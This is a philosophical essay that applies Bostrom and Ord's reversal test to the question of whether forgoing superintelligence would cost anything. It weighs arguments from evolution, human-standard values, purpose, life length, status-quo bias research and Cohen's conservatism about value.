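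The tribe's decision also differs from ours in who would get the benefits. Its members were considering whether to become more intelligent themselves. If we build a superintelligence, a machine will have the greater intelligence, and we may be no more able to enjoy its higher pleasures than a chimpanzee is to enjoy a novel. We might still benefit from the medicine it develops. To share in the rest, we would probably have to let it change us.

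Part of the argument survives without the claim that human lives are better than those of Australopithecus. The tribe's list of benefits would have been badly incomplete, and ours probably is too. But the tribe would have missed just as many harms, since nobody in it could have predicted the hydrogen bomb. Bostrom and Ord accept that surprises can be bad, and say that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected harms are larger than the expected benefits. They still call the uncertainty "a strong consideration" in favour of enhancement. That seems overstated, because the tribe's example doesn't show whether the good surprises ahead are larger than the bad ones.

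The possibility of unforeseen goods is a better argument against the claim that nothing would be lost by forgoing superintelligence. That claim concerns a superintelligence that turns out well, so we can leave out the surprises that would ruin everything. To be confident that such a future would be no better than ours, we would have to know that all its unforeseen goods were worthless or that unforeseen drawbacks would cancel them, and we have little basis for knowing either.

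### Switching the AI off

We can also construct a double reversal test for AI. Suppose that a chronic illness spreads around the world and leaves everyone able to work only four days a week. Research slows by a fifth. Engineers have developed a safe AI that can do the missing fifth, and governments adopt it, so new cures arrive as often as before. Decades later the illness disappears and people return to working five days. If the AI keeps running, there will be a fifth more research than before the illness. Should governments switch it off?

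If research was originally at 100 units, the illness reduced it to 80 and the AI brought it back to 100. Now it is about to rise to 120. Someone who would have adopted the AI, and would not switch it off now, seems to think 120 is better than 100. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, she has a strong prima facie case for building the same AI in a world where nobody has fallen ill.

This test is fairer than the story of the poisoned water in one way, because people can return to the old pace just by turning off a machine. To check that our subject doesn't simply favour leaving things alone, we can also suppose that the AI's licence is about to expire and the machine will stop unless governments renew it. If she would renew it, she is choosing 120 over 100 even though 100 is the default.

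She could also give other answers without contradicting herself. She might refuse the AI when the illness arrives and accept slower research in exchange for a world in which people do all their own thinking. Or she might adopt the AI and later switch it off because she thinks the old pace was best. She would then have to believe that delaying cures is good on balance, and explain why.

The story leaves out several practical questions, most importantly whether the AI is safe and the switch works. In the Noema interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom warned that once someone has developed an unsafe superintelligence, "we can't put it back in the bottle". We can assume safety when asking whether a successful superintelligence would be better than none, but not when deciding whether to build one.

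The double reversal also has to assume that people could manage without the AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which a fully automated world depends on an AI for its survival. Humans no longer understand the technology and can't operate or maintain the factories, so if the AI stops, they may fall back to a primitive level of technology amid violent conflict. They would have a strong reason to leave the AI running even if their grandparents had been wrong to build it. Similarly, a patient who has taken a sedative for years may be in danger if he stops suddenly, but this doesn't show that he should have started. For the test to be useful, we have to suppose that people have kept up their skills and could give up the AI without special hardship. We should also suppose that the AI has no feelings, since otherwise we might keep it running for its own sake.

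An AI that does a fifth of the world's research is not a superintelligence, but Bostrom and Ord's device of repeating the disaster would help extend the argument to one. If the illness struck 45 times, and each time governments added 20 units of AI research and kept them afterwards, research would reach 1,000 units, of which people would do only 100. Someone who was happy with the first few rounds could reasonably want to stop at the tenth, perhaps because human researchers would by then have too small a part in the work. But she would have accepted that the best amount of research is higher than the present amount, and that a ban which kept it at 100 units would involve some loss.

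### Permanent stagnation

The Daily Beast quoted Bostrom as saying in a podcast interview that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence". His theory of existential catastrophe implies something stronger. In his theory, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. One of the four kinds he distinguished in 2013 is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what technology could achieve. If we can't come near those limits without superintelligence, then never building it would be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lived in peace and comfort.

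Toby Ord gives a similar account in *The Precipice*, but it is less clear how it would apply to relinquishment. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction would cut off everything we could have achieved over thousands of generations, and that other outcomes could also erase this potential, such as a catastrophe that brought down civilisation and ruined the environment. A peaceful world that had banned one technology would not have collapsed, and it would be odd to call it a dystopia if its people were free and content. The ban could still meet the general definition if it permanently prevented humanity from achieving most of what it might have.

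This is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that nothing would be lost. Calling stagnation a loss of potential presupposes that the unrealised future would have been better than the actual one. Similarly, a village that never becomes a city has in some sense failed to fulfil its potential, but we regret this only if we think the city would have been better. Bostrom's category describes how large the loss would be if there were one, so we still need the other arguments to show that there would be a loss at all.

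The loss would also have to be permanent. As long as later generations can repeal a ban, they still have the potential to build superintelligence. Even the 10,000 years in H.F.'s world would be a short delay compared with the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth may remain habitable. Whether a ban lasts for two centuries or for ever matters very much on an impersonal view, which counts the good of all possible future lives. It makes almost no difference to people alive today, because they will all be dead by then without some other medical breakthrough.

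## Reasons for thinking present human intelligence is the right level

Bostrom and Ord wrote in 2006 that, beyond the four arguments they discussed, they knew of none in the literature that could meet their challenge. Of those four, only the evolutionary one implies that our present level of intelligence is best. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has since argued that we should judge enhancement by human standards, which would give us a reason to stay near the human range. Others think that achievement and purpose depend on our limits, or that we already have enough.

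Anyone who argues that we would lose nothing by giving up superintelligence, because present human intelligence is the right level, has to explain why both more and less intelligence would be worse. The argument also has to apply to cures for disease, because a permanent ban might deprive us of those as well as of minds that surpass ours.

### Natural selection

If slightly cleverer people had left more descendants, genes for cleverness would have spread, and if slightly duller people had, our brains would have shrunk and used less energy. So the present level presumably worked best for leaving descendants. This is the most direct answer to the reversal test because it gives the same reason against both raising intelligence and lowering it.

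Bostrom and Ord's first reply is that our surroundings have changed. A sweet tooth was useful when high-calorie food was scarce, but now it contributes to obesity and diabetes. Nobody on the savanna had to read, do arithmetic or concentrate on abstract material for hours, so natural selection could not have adapted us to these tasks.

The drawbacks of intelligence have changed as well. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out in *The Wisdom of Nature* that the brain makes up only 2% of our body mass but uses about 20% of our energy, and 60% in newborns. Large heads also made birth dangerous, and a longer childhood was much riskier than it is now. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have made these drawbacks less serious. Our level of intelligence may therefore have been right in the past, but a higher level might be better now.

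Natural selection can also miss improvements that require one large change. Appendicitis often killed our ancestors, who would probably have been better off without an appendix. But people with smaller appendixes get appendicitis more often, so selection can't remove the organ by gradually shrinking it. Even when every step is an improvement, progress can be very slow. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

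The fourth reply is the strongest, because it would hold even if natural selection had worked perfectly. Selection favours whatever helps people pass on their genes, which may not make their lives go well. Cruelty and plunder may have helped our ancestors reproduce, but we don't think the present amount of cruelty is ideal. We also value knowledge and understanding for reasons beyond survival.

Bostrom and Ord accept that the evolutionary answer would work for a trait if its role and trade-offs had stayed the same since the Pleistocene, evolution had had time to find the best value, and the trait affected our well-being just as it affected our ancestors' reproduction. They think relative heart size may well meet these conditions, but intelligence does not.

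Bostrom and Sandberg have more sympathy for the idea that nature knows best. They say that when someone proposes an enhancement, we should ask why we haven't already evolved to be that way. If we can't think of a reason, the enhancement probably has a drawback we haven't noticed. For example, we don't fully understand what sleep is for, so a drug that let us sleep less might do hidden damage. A treatment that gave us more mental energy but made us burn more calories is less worrying, because we can see why evolution wouldn't have favored it when food was scarce. A drug that made us more compassionate might also be acceptable. Our ancestors may have done worse if they spared their enemies, but we might be glad to live among compassionate people.

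This way of thinking helps us decide which treatments to be careful with, but it gives no general reason to think that human intelligence is at its best level. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) add in a footnote to *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that expecting to outdo evolution will become more reasonable as technology advances. If so, an argument from nature's wisdom weakens over time and can hardly justify giving something up forever.

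It is even less clear what we could learn from evolution about minds that did not evolve. Bostrom and Sandberg give silicon chips as an example of something natural selection was never likely to produce. DNA codes only for proteins, which work in water and with weak chemical forces, so no animal has a titanium skeleton either, however useful one might be. The absence of silicon minds in nature is therefore no evidence that they would be bad for us. Bostrom and Sandberg's warning is also about tampering with a complicated organism that we don't understand, and building an artificial mind in a data centre doesn't alter anyone's brain. Artificial minds have not had the very long trial that human minds have had, so we should be careful with them, but this doesn't show that human minds are the best.

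An opponent might say that our instincts are suited to a world in which nobody is much cleverer than we are. Bostrom and Sandberg describe how heroin and crack cocaine hijack a reward system that evolved without them, and a superintelligence might manipulate us just as easily. This is a serious worry, but the mismatch between our instincts and our surroundings is already large. If we wanted to reduce it, we should prefer less technology than we have now, not the present amount.

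The evolutionary answer also fails for disease. Natural selection has preserved the sickle-cell gene in some populations because one copy protects against malaria, although two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, which can be fatal. The fact that evolution preserved the gene is not a reason to leave a child with the disease untreated.

### Value by human standards

Agar is not a typical bioconservative. He had earlier defended parents who want to enhance their future children against Kass and other critics (Bronstein 2010, *Book review*). He argues against radical enhancement, which he defines as raising people's capacities "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings" (Agar 2010, *Thoughts about our species' future*). He accepts some moderate enhancement, to levels "within or close to what is currently possible" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly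 Human Enhancement*).

In *Humanity's End*, Agar argues that which experiences are valuable depends on the species of whoever has them, and that we therefore have a strong reason to remain human. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, he argues that many objections to enhancement are objections to too much of it. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains his reasoning. He asks whether enhancement would be good for the person enhanced, and he uses a distinction that Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated with chess. Prize money is an external good because playing causes it, while the careful planning a player does during the game is an internal good because it is part of playing.

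More ability never makes a person worse off under what Agar calls the objective ideal of enhancement, though each addition may matter less than the one before. It can eventually make her worse off under his anthropocentric ideal, which also counts internal goods. For example, an extra 100 IQ points might be good for her, but an extra 500 might be bad.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 extra points would bring a woman 10 units of external goods and leave her internal goods unchanged. Another 400 points might bring 15 more units of external goods, but make the games and conversations she used to love so trivial that she lost 40 units of internal goods. She would end up 15 units below where she began. If she lost 50 points instead, she would probably lose goods of both kinds, since she would find it harder to earn a living and to follow a good game of chess.

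Agar takes his standard of value from human life, so he can explain why much more or much less intelligence would be worse, and why it is no coincidence that the best level is close to ours. In the same way, a man's best shoe size is close to the size of his feet. This answer is more principled than the evolutionary one because it is directly about what is good for us.

The level of intelligence Agar considers best need not be the present average. Since he accepts moderate enhancement, he can agree with Bostrom and Ord that it would be good if most people were somewhat cleverer. He therefore doesn't favour the present level, and his argument doesn't support those who do.

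Agar's view has two problems. First, it isn't obvious why the internal goods should disappear. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions points out, someone who thinks that more ability is always better for us need not deny that internal goods exist. A cleverer player might get more out of chess, and if she became too clever for it, she could take up a harder game. Children outgrow noughts and crosses without much regret. Agar would have to say that the harder game is good for the creature she has become but not for the woman she was. That is plausible if she no longer cares about anything she used to care about, but less so if she still loves her family and has only changed her hobbies.

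The second problem is that the limit of what is "currently possible" moves. If every generation made its children moderately more intelligent, their descendants would eventually be far more intelligent than us, without anyone taking a radical step. Each generation of parents could truthfully say that they were staying close to what was possible for people like them. Agar could object to the eventual outcome, but he would have to judge it by our standards, and the people living then would have their own.

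Even if Agar is right about people, his argument isn't a reason not to build a superintelligent machine. If machines became superintelligent and we didn't, our own abilities would stay at the level he thinks is good for us, just as owning a calculator doesn't take away a person's ability to add. Agar doesn't deny that more intelligence would bring more external goods, such as cures for disease. It might therefore seem ideal to leave medical research to machines and keep human minds as they are. An opponent of building such machines would have to add that our activities lose their value when a machine can do everything better.

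### Goods that depend on limits

Leon Kass's council on bioethics suggested that a life "with its end out of sight and mind" might be worth less. Many people have a similar feeling about work and achievement. If a machine could write every book and solve every problem, they think, there would be little reason for us to try. (In Kass's own writings, Bostrom and Ord find it hard to tell whether he is worried about the effects of enhancement or objects to the intervention and control themselves. Only a worry about effects is open to the reversal test.)

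The point about mortality is weaker than it seems. Even if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at a 20-year-old's level, as in Bostrom's simplest model, people would still die eventually, and they wouldn't know when. Death is already a distant prospect for a healthy 20-year-old, but we don't usually think her life is worth less than her grandmother's. We might worry that she would become bored or stop taking her choices seriously after several centuries at that age, but nobody has lived that long. The value of keeping death in view also doesn't explain why shorter lives would be worse.

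Whether something is an achievement depends partly on how hard it is for the person who does it. A girl who finally beats her older sister at chess may be as proud as a champion who wins a tournament. If everyone became better at chess, they would still have opponents of their own strength. So the value of achievement gives us no reason to prefer any particular level of ability. That value also doesn't disappear when machines are better than we are. Computers have been able to beat the best human players for decades, and people still play chess because they want to think about the game, not just have someone produce the best moves.

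Superintelligence threatens being needed more than it threatens having challenges. People can set themselves challenges, as golfers do, but they can't make others need them. A nurse values her work partly because her patients would be worse off without it. If a machine could do all of it better, she could still sit with them, and some might prefer her company, but much of what made her work important would be gone. This loss could follow even if superintelligence goes well, as in the world of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*.

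If it is good for us to be needed, we can apply the reversal test by asking whether we should have less technology, so that we are needed more. Without antibiotics, hospitals would need many more nurses, and families would spend more time caring for one another. Hardly anyone would give up antibiotics for this reason. An opponent of superintelligence can agree, and say that the extra illness would far outweigh the added purpose. But then she is weighing purpose against health, as the library member weighed one thing against another with her three-week loans, and has to explain why the balance is best at today's level of technology.

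She could give a better answer by saying that purpose isn't lost at a steady rate. If machines take over half of our work, we can do more of the other half, but if they take over all of it, we have nothing left to move to. A man who hands over some of his duties at sixty may be delighted, and still be miserable when his firm no longer needs him at all. If so, the best level of machine intelligence would be somewhat below the point where people are no longer needed for anything important.

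Of the answers discussed here, this one probably helps an opponent of superintelligence most, because it explains what is wrong with an artificial system that greatly outperforms us in nearly everything. It also explains why less capable machines could be worse, since below that point better machines still bring cures without making us superfluous. But it supports stopping at some later point, which nobody can yet identify, rather than at today's level.

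The argument that superintelligence would deprive us of purpose is also weak when applied to disease. An oncologist might hope that nobody ever finds a cure for cancer because she would miss being needed. We might sympathise with her, but we wouldn't think her purpose was worth her patients' lives. If a cure required superintelligence, an opponent who said we would be no worse off without superintelligence would have to claim that the sense of purpose we kept was worth at least as much as those lives. Someone could defend that claim by arguing that almost everybody would find life empty without necessary work. But many retired people and children seem to live happily without it, although they live among others who work.

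### The full cup

A different kind of answer is that we don't need more intelligence. This argument requires only that longer lives or greater knowledge would add very little, not that they would be harmful. Bostrom describes a similar view about length of life, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer is not significantly better, because a human life is like a cup that holds only so much.

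This view explains why less would be worse without claiming that more would be worse too. It holds that the value of a life rises with its length until about seventy and then levels off, so all lifespans above that are equally good. It differs from what bioethicists call fair innings, on which someone who dies young misses a fair share of years. Bostrom observes that if living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years too, but the point at which value levels off would still be about seventy.

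The full-cup view greatly lowers the risk we should accept. Suppose a woman of thirty can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before she turns seventy without superintelligence, since she might die early. If a successful superintelligence would guarantee her all 40, and we count nothing after that, launching it now is better for her only if (1 − x) × 40 > 36, where x is the probability that it immediately kills everyone. She should therefore accept a risk of at most 10%, compared with 97% in Bostrom's simplest model. An old man whose cup is already full would have little to lose, and little to gain except better health.

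Bostrom concludes that on the full-cup view we should wait significantly longer before launching superintelligence, especially if we give priority to people who are worse off. The young would then have the stronger claim, because they haven't yet had their seventy years and are the ones who would lose those years in a disaster. This is a good reason for delay, but it doesn't show that we would lose nothing by waiting for ever. The woman in the example would still lose four years on average, and a child who dies of leukaemia loses more than sixty. As Bostrom says, much of what we hope for from superintelligence is a better life and not only a longer one, and even someone with a full cup could enjoy a better life.

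He also argues that the view is mistaken. People who say that seventy or eighty years are enough may just not want more of the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with old age. It doesn't follow that a woman of eighty would have nothing to gain from another eighty years if she had the health of a twenty-year-old and her friends were still alive.

Bostrom also mentions a 1998 study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged eighty or over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Their surrogate decision-makers underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

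This is good evidence that old people in poor health value their lives more than others think they do. It is weaker evidence about very long lives. A patient who wants another year at eighty-five might not want one at 850, and a defender of the full cup could say that we often want things that would add little to our lives, such as more food after a large meal. The patients in the second round had also survived the year, so they may have had more to live for. But the defender would need a reason to think the patients are wrong about their own lives, and the study makes it harder to claim that everybody privately agrees with the full-cup view.

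The view that a human life is full at about seventy is also suspicious because global life expectancy at birth is now about 73, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if lives became full at almost exactly the age people now reach on average. We can ask someone who holds this view to imagine that people have always lived in good health to 200. If she would think that their last 130 years added almost nothing, and that it would hardly matter if a disease took those years away, she passes the reversal test. If she would think the disease a catastrophe, she may have picked seventy because it is what she is used to.

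One could extend the view from lives to knowledge, and say that humanity already knows enough. That is hard to believe while people are dying of diseases we don't know how to treat. It is easier to believe about a distant future in which we had cured them all, and someone who thinks lesser AI will get us there could hold that we would have no use for a superintelligence afterwards. But she would only be claiming that we will know enough one day.

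### Accepting the reversal

An opponent who thinks the present level is already too high doesn't have to explain why it is best. Sandel takes this position on parental control, and Stop AI takes it on machine intelligence. It is a much less common position on human intelligence, but it is consistent. Someone might think that humans became dangerously intelligent when they learned to build nuclear weapons, and that a slightly less intelligent humanity would last longer and be just as happy.

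Someone who thinks less intelligence would be better overall can't be accused of status-quo bias, but she has to accept some uncomfortable conclusions. Many countries have removed lead from petrol, partly because it damages children's brains. She should regret the resulting gain in intelligence, even if she is glad that the children are healthier in other ways. In the story of the poisoned water, she would have to say that the consequences would be better if everyone refused the therapy. She needn't recommend poisoning anybody, since she may think it wrong to harm people whatever the consequences, but she has to welcome an accident that makes a whole population less intelligent.

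She could make her position more attractive by being more specific. She may dislike our ability to make weapons, and she can wish we had less of it without wishing we had fewer doctors. This view is sensible and common, but it no longer gives her a reason to think that a safe superintelligence would make things worse, because she has no objection to one that discovers medicines and refuses to design bombs.

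An opponent of superintelligence who says we would lose nothing by giving up the cures it might bring would have to want less medical knowledge than we have now. She might say that doctors keep too many people alive, or that we were better off when we accepted illness as part of life. Then she should be willing to give up vaccines and antibiotics, or explain why they are worth keeping when the next cure would not be. Relinquishing superintelligence also wouldn't satisfy her, because it would leave us with more hospitals and laboratories than she thinks we should have. She would be asking most other opponents of superintelligence to give up part of the world they want to protect. Some of them share the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that valuable things deserve protection simply because they exist.

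## Whether preferring what exists is a bias

If Cohen is right, we can have a good reason to keep what exists even when we could replace it with something better. Many economists regard that preference as irrational, and Bostrom and Ord cite experiments on it as grounds for suspecting that opponents of enhancement have a status-quo bias. The experiments leave little doubt that people favour what they already have, but it is much less clear that they are wrong to do so.

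### Mugs, shares and electricity

Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which two groups of students filled in a short questionnaire. Each student in one group then received a decorated mug as a reward, and each student in the other received a large bar of Swiss chocolate. They could swap by raising a card marked "Trade", but about 90% kept what they had. Since chance had decided who got which, about half the students should have started with the reward they would have liked less.

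Bostrom and Ord admit that the students' reluctance to give up their mugs may not be a bias. The students may have become fond of the mugs within minutes, and it isn't irrational to keep something you are fond of. But fondness doesn't excuse a mistaken judgement about what would be good for the world. Someone making that judgement has to consider how much other people would mind a change, and may also get this wrong, since people tend to overestimate how long emotional reactions last.

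Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, studied choices that fondness is less likely to explain. They gave 486 students questionnaires, mostly about imaginary decisions. In one question, the student had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Other students read that the great-uncle had already put a significant part of the money into one of these, and that the taxes and brokers' fees for switching would be insignificant. An investment was much more popular when the great-uncle had already chosen it.

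Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the size of the effect with an election. Their results suggest that if four candidates would each get 25% of the vote with no incumbent, an incumbent among them would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference and stronger when they had more options. Most of the students they tested readily accepted afterwards that people in general behave like this, but were slightly sceptical that they did so themselves.

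The original experiments were too small to measure the effect precisely. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) asked 311 Americans two of the questions online, and a year later asked 316 more those two and two others. They found the bias again in the questions about investments, jobs at different colleges and a budget for road safety, but little or no sign of it in the question about the colour of a new car.

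In the investment question, the odds of choosing an option were 1.66 to 3.15 times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was. (Tripling the odds would raise the share of people choosing an option from a quarter to half.) The evidence for individual investments was uneven, and the difference for the two companies was not statistically significant.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that car colour was different because a buyer can change it easily and knows what she will get. A lecturer who moves to another college has to find a house and make new friends, and can't know whether she will like the job. People may have considered such difficulties and risks even though the question didn't mention them. If so, part of the apparent bias is ordinary caution. This fits the investment results, where the question ruled out the costs of switching and the effect was smaller than for jobs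 or road safety. But the effect didn't disappear, so caution is probably not the whole explanation.

There is also evidence from people's real circumstances. Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some of the customers already had a much more reliable supply than the others. Bostrom and Ord give the results:

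| Customers | Preferred their own combination | Preferred the other group's |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable supply | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Less reliable supply | 58.3% | 5.8% |

These customers were not assigned to their suppliers at random, so the groups may have had different needs. People who often lose power may have bought torches and gas cookers, which would make a reliable supply less valuable to them. These differences could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

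Car insurance gives a similar result. According to Xiao and colleagues, 75% of Pennsylvanians kept a full right to sue when they could have given it up for a lower premium. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay more to get that right, only 20% did. Drivers in two neighbouring states are unlikely to have needed it so differently.

The usual explanation for preferring what exists is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If a change would bring an equal gain and loss, the loss seems larger, so people stay where they are. The psychologist Scott Eidelman and his colleagues described a different explanation, existence bias, which is the tendency to assume without much thought that whatever exists is good. Existence bias would especially undermine the view that we would lose nothing without superintelligence, because someone who assumes that the present world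 is good may never ask what it lacks.

### How to measure the bias about superintelligence

None of these experiments was about superintelligence. They studied how people choose mugs, shares and electricity, and they give only a weak reason to suspect opponents of superintelligence of status-quo bias. Superintelligence would involve enormous risks and transition costs, so most opponents would have grounds for caution even if they had no bias.

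Researchers could test the suspicion with a survey modelled on the investment question. Everyone would read about the same two societies. In one, a safe superintelligence has cured most diseases and does most of the important work. In the other, people do that work with the help of simpler machines, and more of them die young. The researchers would then divide the respondents into three groups at random:

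- Members of the neutral group would hear that settlers are about to found a society and can choose either kind.
- Members of another group would hear that the society has always lived without superintelligence and could now adopt it.
- The rest would hear that it has had superintelligence for two hundred years and could now give it up.

Everyone would say which society is better. Suppose that 40% of the neutral group preferred the society without superintelligence, compared with 65% of the group whose existing society had no superintelligence and 20% of the group whose existing society had it. The answers would then depend heavily on which society already existed. The researchers would also have to tell everyone that switching would be quick, safe and free, and check that they believed it.

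In 1980, the American brewery Schlitz ran a comparison like the neutral version. On live television, it served its own beer and Budweiser in unmarked containers to 100 people who had sworn that they drank at least twelve Budweisers a week. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that between 45% and 55% preferred Schlitz. The tasting showed that the drinkers' loyalty did not depend on taste alone, but not that they were wrong to be loyal. Similarly, a large difference between the survey groups would show that the status quo affected people's answers, but a philosopher could still argue that it should.

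### Cohen's conservatism

Cohen, a Marxist, defended conservatism about value in "Rescuing Conservatism", a view that has little to do with party politics. He thought we have reason to keep existing valuable things, even if we could replace them with things of equal or greater value.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved *David* from a unique material and later realised he could destroy the statue and use the material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. If beauty were all that mattered, he should do so. Cohen would say he should keep *David*, because we should value that particular statue and not only the amount of beauty in it.

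Cohen called this "particular value" and distinguished it from "personal value", which a thing has because of its relation to someone. For example, a woman wouldn't exchange the wedding dress she wore for a more beautiful one, even though it may be worth little to anyone else. Pugh and colleagues also imagine a family who could put down their slow, arthritic dog and get a livelier puppy. The puppy might be a better pet, but replacing the dog for this reason would show that the family had never properly valued her.

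Jacob Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) applies Cohen's view to the psychologists' findings and argues that status-quo bias is sometimes fully rational. Nebel uses the term for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not there is a good reason for it. Bostrom and Ord define the bias as inappropriate, so the preferences Nebel defends would not count as bias under their definition.

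He doesn't think mere existence is enough to justify preferring something. Suppose a genie offers to make everyone in Britain drive on the right, and will change all the signs and give drivers vivid memories of driving on that side. As Nebel says, many people would see no reason to refuse just because the British now drive on the left. Keeping left isn't valuable in itself. It would be different if someone offered to replace our children. In the Book of Job, Satan destroys Job's family, and God later gives him ten more children. However good these children are, Job still has reason to wish he had never lost the others.

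Nebel also doubts that economists can call the bias irrational if they think rationality depends only on getting what we want. People often prefer the status quo even when they know as much about the alternatives as they do about it, so better information wouldn't always change their minds. To call their preference arbitrary is to say that the status quo gives them no good reason for it, and Cohen and his critics disagree about whether it does.

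### Passing the test without a peak

A conservative about value can reject both more and less of something without claiming that the present amount is best. Suppose that raising everyone's intelligence from 100 to 105 would bring 5 units of benefit, lowering it to 95 would do 5 units of harm, and either change would do another 8 units of harm by disrupting existing ways of life. Raising intelligence would leave us 3 units worse off, and lowering it would leave us 13 units worse off. The conservative rejects both changes, although she agrees that people founding a new society should choose 105.

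This avoids the coincidence that made Bostrom and Ord suspicious. If people had always been at 105, she would want to keep 105. Pugh and colleagues think this gives her an advantage over other bioconservatives, who have to explain why the features evolution happened to give us are special. She can say they matter because we have them.

But she also has to say how much they matter. If an increase to 105 would bring 20 units of benefit instead of 5, she should accept it. Cohen agreed that a large enough improvement could justify replacing something valuable, as long as we regretted what we lost. Nebel therefore says that conservatism only partly helps an opponent of enhancement, because the reason it gives her may not outweigh the benefits.

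The double reversal test roughly measures how strong this reason is. When the poison leaves the water and people begin to rise from 100 to 105, their existing ways of life will change just as they would if everyone took the therapy today. A conservative should therefore see some reason to stop the rise. If she would let it happen even when a free, harmless additive could prevent it, she must think this reason is weaker than the benefits, or that there is something else wrong with preventing it.

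Bostrom and Ord might also reply that Cohen's principle is just a more respectable form of status-quo bias. Nebel has a similar suspicion, although he thinks preferring what exists can be rational. The intuition about Job's children is hard to dismiss as a mistake, but some intuitions about objects may be less reliable. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo carved *Eve* from spare material, without harming *David*, and then immediately thought of an even better statue that he could make only by destroying *Eve*. We would mind losing *Eve* much less than losing *David*. They conclude that our reluctance to destroy *David* comes largely from its long history and not from the mere fact that it exists.

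If they are right, conservatism doesn't justify what the students did with their mugs, which they had owned for only a few minutes and could easily replace. Conservatism also gives an investor no reason to keep treasury bills. People therefore favour the status quo even when nothing is worth conserving. They probably also do so when something is, which would lead them to give a good reason too much weight. Nebel himself warns that people may use conservatism to rationalise their preferences.

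Conservatism may give someone a reason to relinquish superintelligence, but it doesn't show that we would lose nothing by doing so. Cohen's principle applies even when the replacement would be better, so someone who relies on it can accept that a future with superintelligence would be better than one without. Similarly, a man may be right to keep his grandfather's watch instead of buying a more accurate one, even though he gives up some accuracy.

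She could try to close this gap with an argument Nebel borrows from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and you could save both by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Nebel thinks it would be wrong to take it, and that your doing the right thing may make the world in which the strangers die the better one overall. In the same way, preserving what we ought to preserve might make a future without superintelligence better than it would otherwise be.

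This might work if the two futures were nearly equal in other respects. Nebel says that if anyone doubts his verdict about the lifebuoy, we can change the case until rightness only has to break a tie. But if superintelligence would prevent millions of early deaths, the futures are not nearly equal. An opponent of superintelligence also has to show first that giving it up is right. That depends partly on how much we would lose, so the opponent can't use the rightness of giving it up to prove that the loss is small.

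Conservatives about value can also be accused of inconsistency, because they may prefer one thing while it exists and then prefer its replacement. Nebel replies that a preference can depend on where we start. Someone can reasonably say that we should keep A if we have A and keep B if we have B, just as she can be glad she married her husband while knowing she might have been equally glad to marry someone else. But on this view, people born into a world with a safe and valuable superintelligence could have as much reason to keep it as we have to keep our world. These reasons don't show that our world is at least as good as theirs.

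### What superintelligence would destroy

A conservative has no objection to *Eve* if Michelangelo can carve her from spare material. Superintelligence might also be an addition that replaces nothing. If engineers built one in a data centre, *David* would still be in Florence, people would still speak Portuguese and families would keep their dogs. Someone who opposes superintelligence to protect existing things therefore has to say which of them it would damage.

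She could reply that we can spoil something without removing any part of it. Pugh and colleagues discuss All Souls, the Oxford college that Cohen used as an example. Over the centuries it has acquired new buildings, plumbing and electricity, and its members have gone from quills to typewriters to computers, but it is still recognisably the same college. A glass tower in the middle of the main quad would threaten that identity, even if the tower were beautiful and nobody touched the old walls.

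The best candidates for this kind of damage are probably human practices, which Nebel includes among the things that can be worth preserving. In science, for example, people have for centuries investigated the world, argued about it and taught their students what they found. If a superintelligence could answer every question before people had time to study it, they might continue to do research only as a pastime. This would be a loss even if we learned much more, and a conservative can explain why it matters without claiming that human minds are better than others.

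It is less clear that the loss is inevitable. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects what is already there, which they think depends on whether the thing's form and function stay continuous with its past. Being slow isn't enough, since a glass tower would spoil the quad even if the builders took fifty years, and it isn't always necessary, since electricians could wire the college discreetly in a week. They allow, though, that some radical changes may have to be slow to preserve this continuity.

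People could apply the same standard to superintelligence. They might use it for medicine while keeping philosophy and the courts for themselves, or have it check human proofs but not write its own. A conservative has good reason to insist on arrangements like these. To defend a permanent ban, she would have to argue that no arrangement could be organic, however long people took and however carefully they designed it.

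Her best argument may come from an example of Cohen's. A man gradually replaces defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen finds this ghastly even though every substitute works. Similarly, a society might let machines run its hospitals, then its schools, then its courts, with good reasons each time. Its members could later find that hardly anything they valued was still done by people. This is a reason to watch the cumulative change as well as each step, but it doesn't show that the first few steps are bad.

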